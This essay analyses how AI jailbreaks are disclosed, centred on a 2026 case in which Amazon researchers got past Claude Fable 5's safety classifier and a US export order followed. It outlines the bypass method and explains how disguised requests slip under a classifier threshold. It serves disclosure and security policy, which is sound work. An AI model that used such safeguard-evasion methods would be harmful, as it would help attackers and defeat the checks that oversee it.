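A finding by a known tester can be more credible without including more technical detail. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed in the system card for GPT-5.6 that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Readers learned which model was affected, what kind of request the jailbreaks worked on, and roughly how much effort they took to find. Readers had good reason to believe the finding because the company had published an unflattering result about its own product.

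A public demonstration is another option. In October 2026 the security firm Calif showed a conference in Paris that it could jailbreak an iPhone 18 Pro, meaning remove Apple's restrictions on it, but published no technical details. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that Apple fixed most of the flaws ten days later and credited Calif. The demonstration let the audience see that the firm's claim was true, though it may not have sped up the repair, because Apple may already have been working on it.

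A finder who wants credit later can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. If the finder adds random characters to the text first, nobody can feasibly reconstruct it from the hash. When the finder reveals the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the finder had the text on the earlier date. This proves only that the text existed, so an independent tester still has to confirm that the jailbreak worked.

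### The DNA-screening precedent

Biologists have already handled a similar case. Companies that make DNA to order use software, in effect a filter, to check for dangerous sequences. In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that this software could miss some dangerous proteins that AI design tools had altered. Before publishing, they told the makers of the software and other specialists in confidence, and helped to develop and test repairs.

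The repaired tools caught about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to remain harmful. Because the repair was incomplete, the researchers published the general problem and the detection rates but not the sensitive data. Other researchers who want the data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation that checks who they are and why they want it. The organisation can grant access to different parts of the data according to how dangerous they are.

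This worked partly because only a few groups make the screening software, and they were willing to cooperate. The process took about two years, which would be far too long for a jailbreak that attackers might find within days. DNA companies outside the confidential group would have had no warning during that time, so an early notice that the weakness existed could have helped them.

The method of sharing the data would transfer more easily to AI. Owiredu-Ashley and Mukhopadhyay both offer some of their withheld material to other researchers, but applicants must ask the author, who may have no good way to check them and may later move to other work. An independent body could apply the same rules to every jailbreak dataset and record who has received each one.

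## The report that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The biologists who found the gap in DNA screening worked confidentially on a fix for about two years before publishing. When Amazon researchers got past the safety filter of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had at most three days before the US government put export controls on the model. The company then switched it off for everyone until 1 July. Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from the parties to the dispute or from unnamed people close to them.

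### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. It had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe an earlier fight over military use of Anthropic's models and cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list officials had approved for access to Mythos. According to the same report, the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

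Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Its researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the bypass and that the officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models.

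The Axios account sounds less accidental. Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June are hard to reconcile. An official told Axios that the administration talked to Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to persuade it to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

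The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export, even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. It therefore had to cut off all users, as Mitchell explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

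Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without agreement. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, although customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

### Who had the report first

Anthropic probably heard about the bypass before the government did. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's calls. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* gives the same order of events, but only as reported elsewhere. Neither account gives a date, so the time between the two notifications is unknown. Three days after the shutdown, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted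 Anthropic.

Hearing about a bypass is also different from having the full report. Anthropic wrote in its statement on Friday evening that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so the report presumably came from Amazon. However, The Atlantic calls it the White House's report in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

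Anthropic gave a copy of the report to Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who later criticised the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she describes the report as a third-party research paper and suggests that she received it before the order. Kahn repeats an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have helped to provoke the order, which makes sense only if she had the paper before the order. Anthropic therefore very likely had the report before Friday evening. Whether it had the full text before Amazon's calls on Thursday is unknown.

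Nobody appears to have published the report in June. A few days after the order, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic's account of 30 June summarises the findings without reproducing them. It is unclear whether Amazon has released the report since.

Amazon's reason for testing the model is also unclear. Fortune (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. If so, officials would have expected to hear the results, and Jassy's call looks less like a finder bypassing the vendor to reach the government.

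### What the bypass gave an attacker

According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got Fable 5 to do security work it had at first refused, then turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps. Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

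Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access to no capability specific to Mythos.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the choice of tasks limits what the test can prove. Known and planted flaws are comparatively easy to find, and the known ones may have been in the model's training data. The comparison does show that Amazon's results, as Anthropic describes them, were no evidence of a special danger, but it can't show what the same method would have unlocked on difficult code with undiscovered flaws. Kahn points out that Mythos stood out for finding several vulnerabilities and linking them into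 a complete attack by itself, and that the bypass Moussouris describes did not unlock this ability.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is useful support from outside Anthropic, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so they were judging from what they knew of AI models in general.

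The fullest public statement of the administration's case comes from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on 13 June that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He presented this as his belief, based on conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account from one side.

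The claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model fits the other evidence. Its own source says it argued to the officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same, and Fable 5 stayed online for hours after the 90 minutes had passed. The claim that it refused to repair the bypass is harder to assess, because nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, and the eventual repair took more than two weeks.

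Fortune and Tom's Hardware summarise a Semafor report differently, and neither version has public evidence behind it. According to Fortune, Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. In Tom's Hardware's summary, Semafor reported that such a group had gained access to Mythos, which need not have involved the bypass. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. If attackers were already using the method, officials had a much better reason to hurry, but they haven't publicly argued this.

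Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Her opinion carries weight because she had read the paper, helped write the international standards on disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but the company had chosen her, and she was campaigning against the order. An official complained to Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't rebut her reading of the report.

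thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary on the episode, agrees that there was no real jailbreak but thinks that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked. On this view, a government that asserts an emergency should get some deference at first, and then has to show that it had a good reason. That seems right for a pause of a day or two. Anthropic would have lost much less than it did, and the government could have used the time to put its evidence in writing.

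The dispute may have been partly about tone. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and would never have received the order if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A few days later, in another Axios report that Willison quotes, a source suggested that a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy" might resolve the dispute, but a developer can't test a filter against that standard.

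### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic made the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how the margin works, suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly harmful), and dangerous requests normally score above 60. An attacker might disguise a dangerous request well enough to lower its score by 20 points. A request that should score 70 would then score 50, which gets past a threshold of 60 but not a threshold of 30. The lower threshold also blocks a programmer's harmless question that scores 40, though if the programmer happens to use the same disguise, the question scores 20 and gets an answer.

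The example is simplified, since disguises don't really subtract a fixed number of points, but it shows why the first bypasses people find will usually let through requests that the filter would otherwise have only narrowly blocked. Anthropic says Amazon's finding is a bypass of this kind.

A filter with a wide safety margin therefore has more minor bypasses, because it blocks more harmless work that people can find ways to unblock. Anthropic says that other public models found the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, so their developers had nothing to repair. If governments treat every bypass as a failure, a developer can protect itself by blocking less, which is the opposite of what governments want.

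To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. What gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the technique, or for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags. Users had already complained that the filter was too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

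Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the filter before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If this report is correct, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led it to order the ban.

The repair did little to reduce the danger that officials had cited. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The block therefore barely hinders an attacker unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also stop the request.

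Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first part, at least for the exact technique, while the extra blocking of harmless requests supports the second. Such blocking disrupted a company's defence in a later case, although it didn't involve Fable 5 specifically. In *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece in Mint, two Yale law students describe an October attack on OpenCode, which makes a coding tool. The company used leading AI models to defend itself until their filters were triggered and the models refused to continue. OpenAI happened to approve its application for less restricted access during the attack.

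### Measured against coordinated disclosure

The table sets the episode beside the usual steps.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Private report to the vendor | Probably yes, on an unknown date |
| Acknowledgement | Unknown |
| Agreement on severity | None, and no common scale existed |
| Time to repair before outside action | Three days at most |
| Repair | Yes, but only after the shutdown |
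| Independent retest | Yes, by CAISI, according to Anthropic |
| Public advisory | Anthropic's own account on 30 June |
| Credit to the finder | To Amazon's researchers, without names |

Even if Amazon had written to Anthropic on the day of the release, Lutnick's order would have arrived before the NCSC's five working days for an acknowledgement were over. CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period would have lasted until late July.

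Those periods limit when a finder publishes, but they don't stop it from also warning a government. That warning should go to people who can test the claim. Jassy spoke to White House officials and the Treasury Secretary, and Anthropic says the joint review of the evidence took place in the two weeks after the order. CAISI could have run the reported technique on Fable 5 and several weaker models over a weekend. Officials would then have known whether Anthropic's main argument was true before they restricted anything.

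According to press accounts, officials demanded during the talks that Anthropic build a filter that could not be bypassed. Anthropic probably could not have done this, as it had warned at launch. It also could not apply the order only to foreign nationals. An order that gave the company a week to restrict cybersecurity requests, while leaving the rest of the model available, would have been easier to follow and would have addressed the danger more directly.

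The shutdown mostly hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Fable 5's users lost access for about eighteen days, including those who had never asked it about security. The defenders Anthropic had trusted with Mythos 5 also lost access to that model, for two weeks in the case of the first US organisations to get it back and longer for foreign ones. Anthropic lost business while it was preparing to list its shares. Attackers lost the same models as everyone else, but if the comparison with weaker models is right, they could carry on with another one. After 1 July, the people still affected were programmers whose harmless requests the new classifier blocked.

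### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the fixes for independent testing. It will set up teams and supply computing power for joint research. It will also work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

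Anthropic also promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Its most visible follow-ups are the open reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks and the CJS severity scale. The commitments to the government mostly concern private dealings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept them.

Anthropic's second commitment was to report significant jailbreaks. It considered Amazon's finding minor, so the commitment, read literally, would not have required it to report the same finding. A shared severity scale would help only if the government accepted the company's grade or could check it.

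The government made no comparable public promise, such as to provide written evidence or a minimum period of notice before the next order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing of new models. That clause doesn't limit powers under other laws, and Lutnick used export law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

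### The clearinghouse by late 2026

In the same executive order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part. Senator Mark Warner had already objected that a purely voluntary scheme would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

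The White House (2026) announced the result, Gold Eagle, in mid-July and promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before". Gold Eagle can't order any company to make repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

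A more modest tool opened in August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes how it takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then become cases on CERT/CC's VINCE platform. The tool could still save analysts a good deal of time.

Gold Eagle probably would not have helped with Amazon's report, because it covers flaws in software, such as those Fable 5 identified in the test code. Amazon had found a flaw in the filter meant to stop Fable 5 from identifying them. A company with a similar finding could send it to CERT/CC or CAISI, or telephone a cabinet secretary, as happened in this case.

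GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reported that the clearinghouse's success would depend on whether companies trusted it enough to share what they find. The Fable 5 shutdown gives AI developers a reason to hesitate, because they saw how quickly a report about a competitor's model led to an export order. Gold Eagle also relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits over the cybersecurity information they share, according to The Record. Mondaq warned that the law would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it, though renewal had wide support.

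There is little public evidence so far of what Gold Eagle has achieved, and its management may change. By late November the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).
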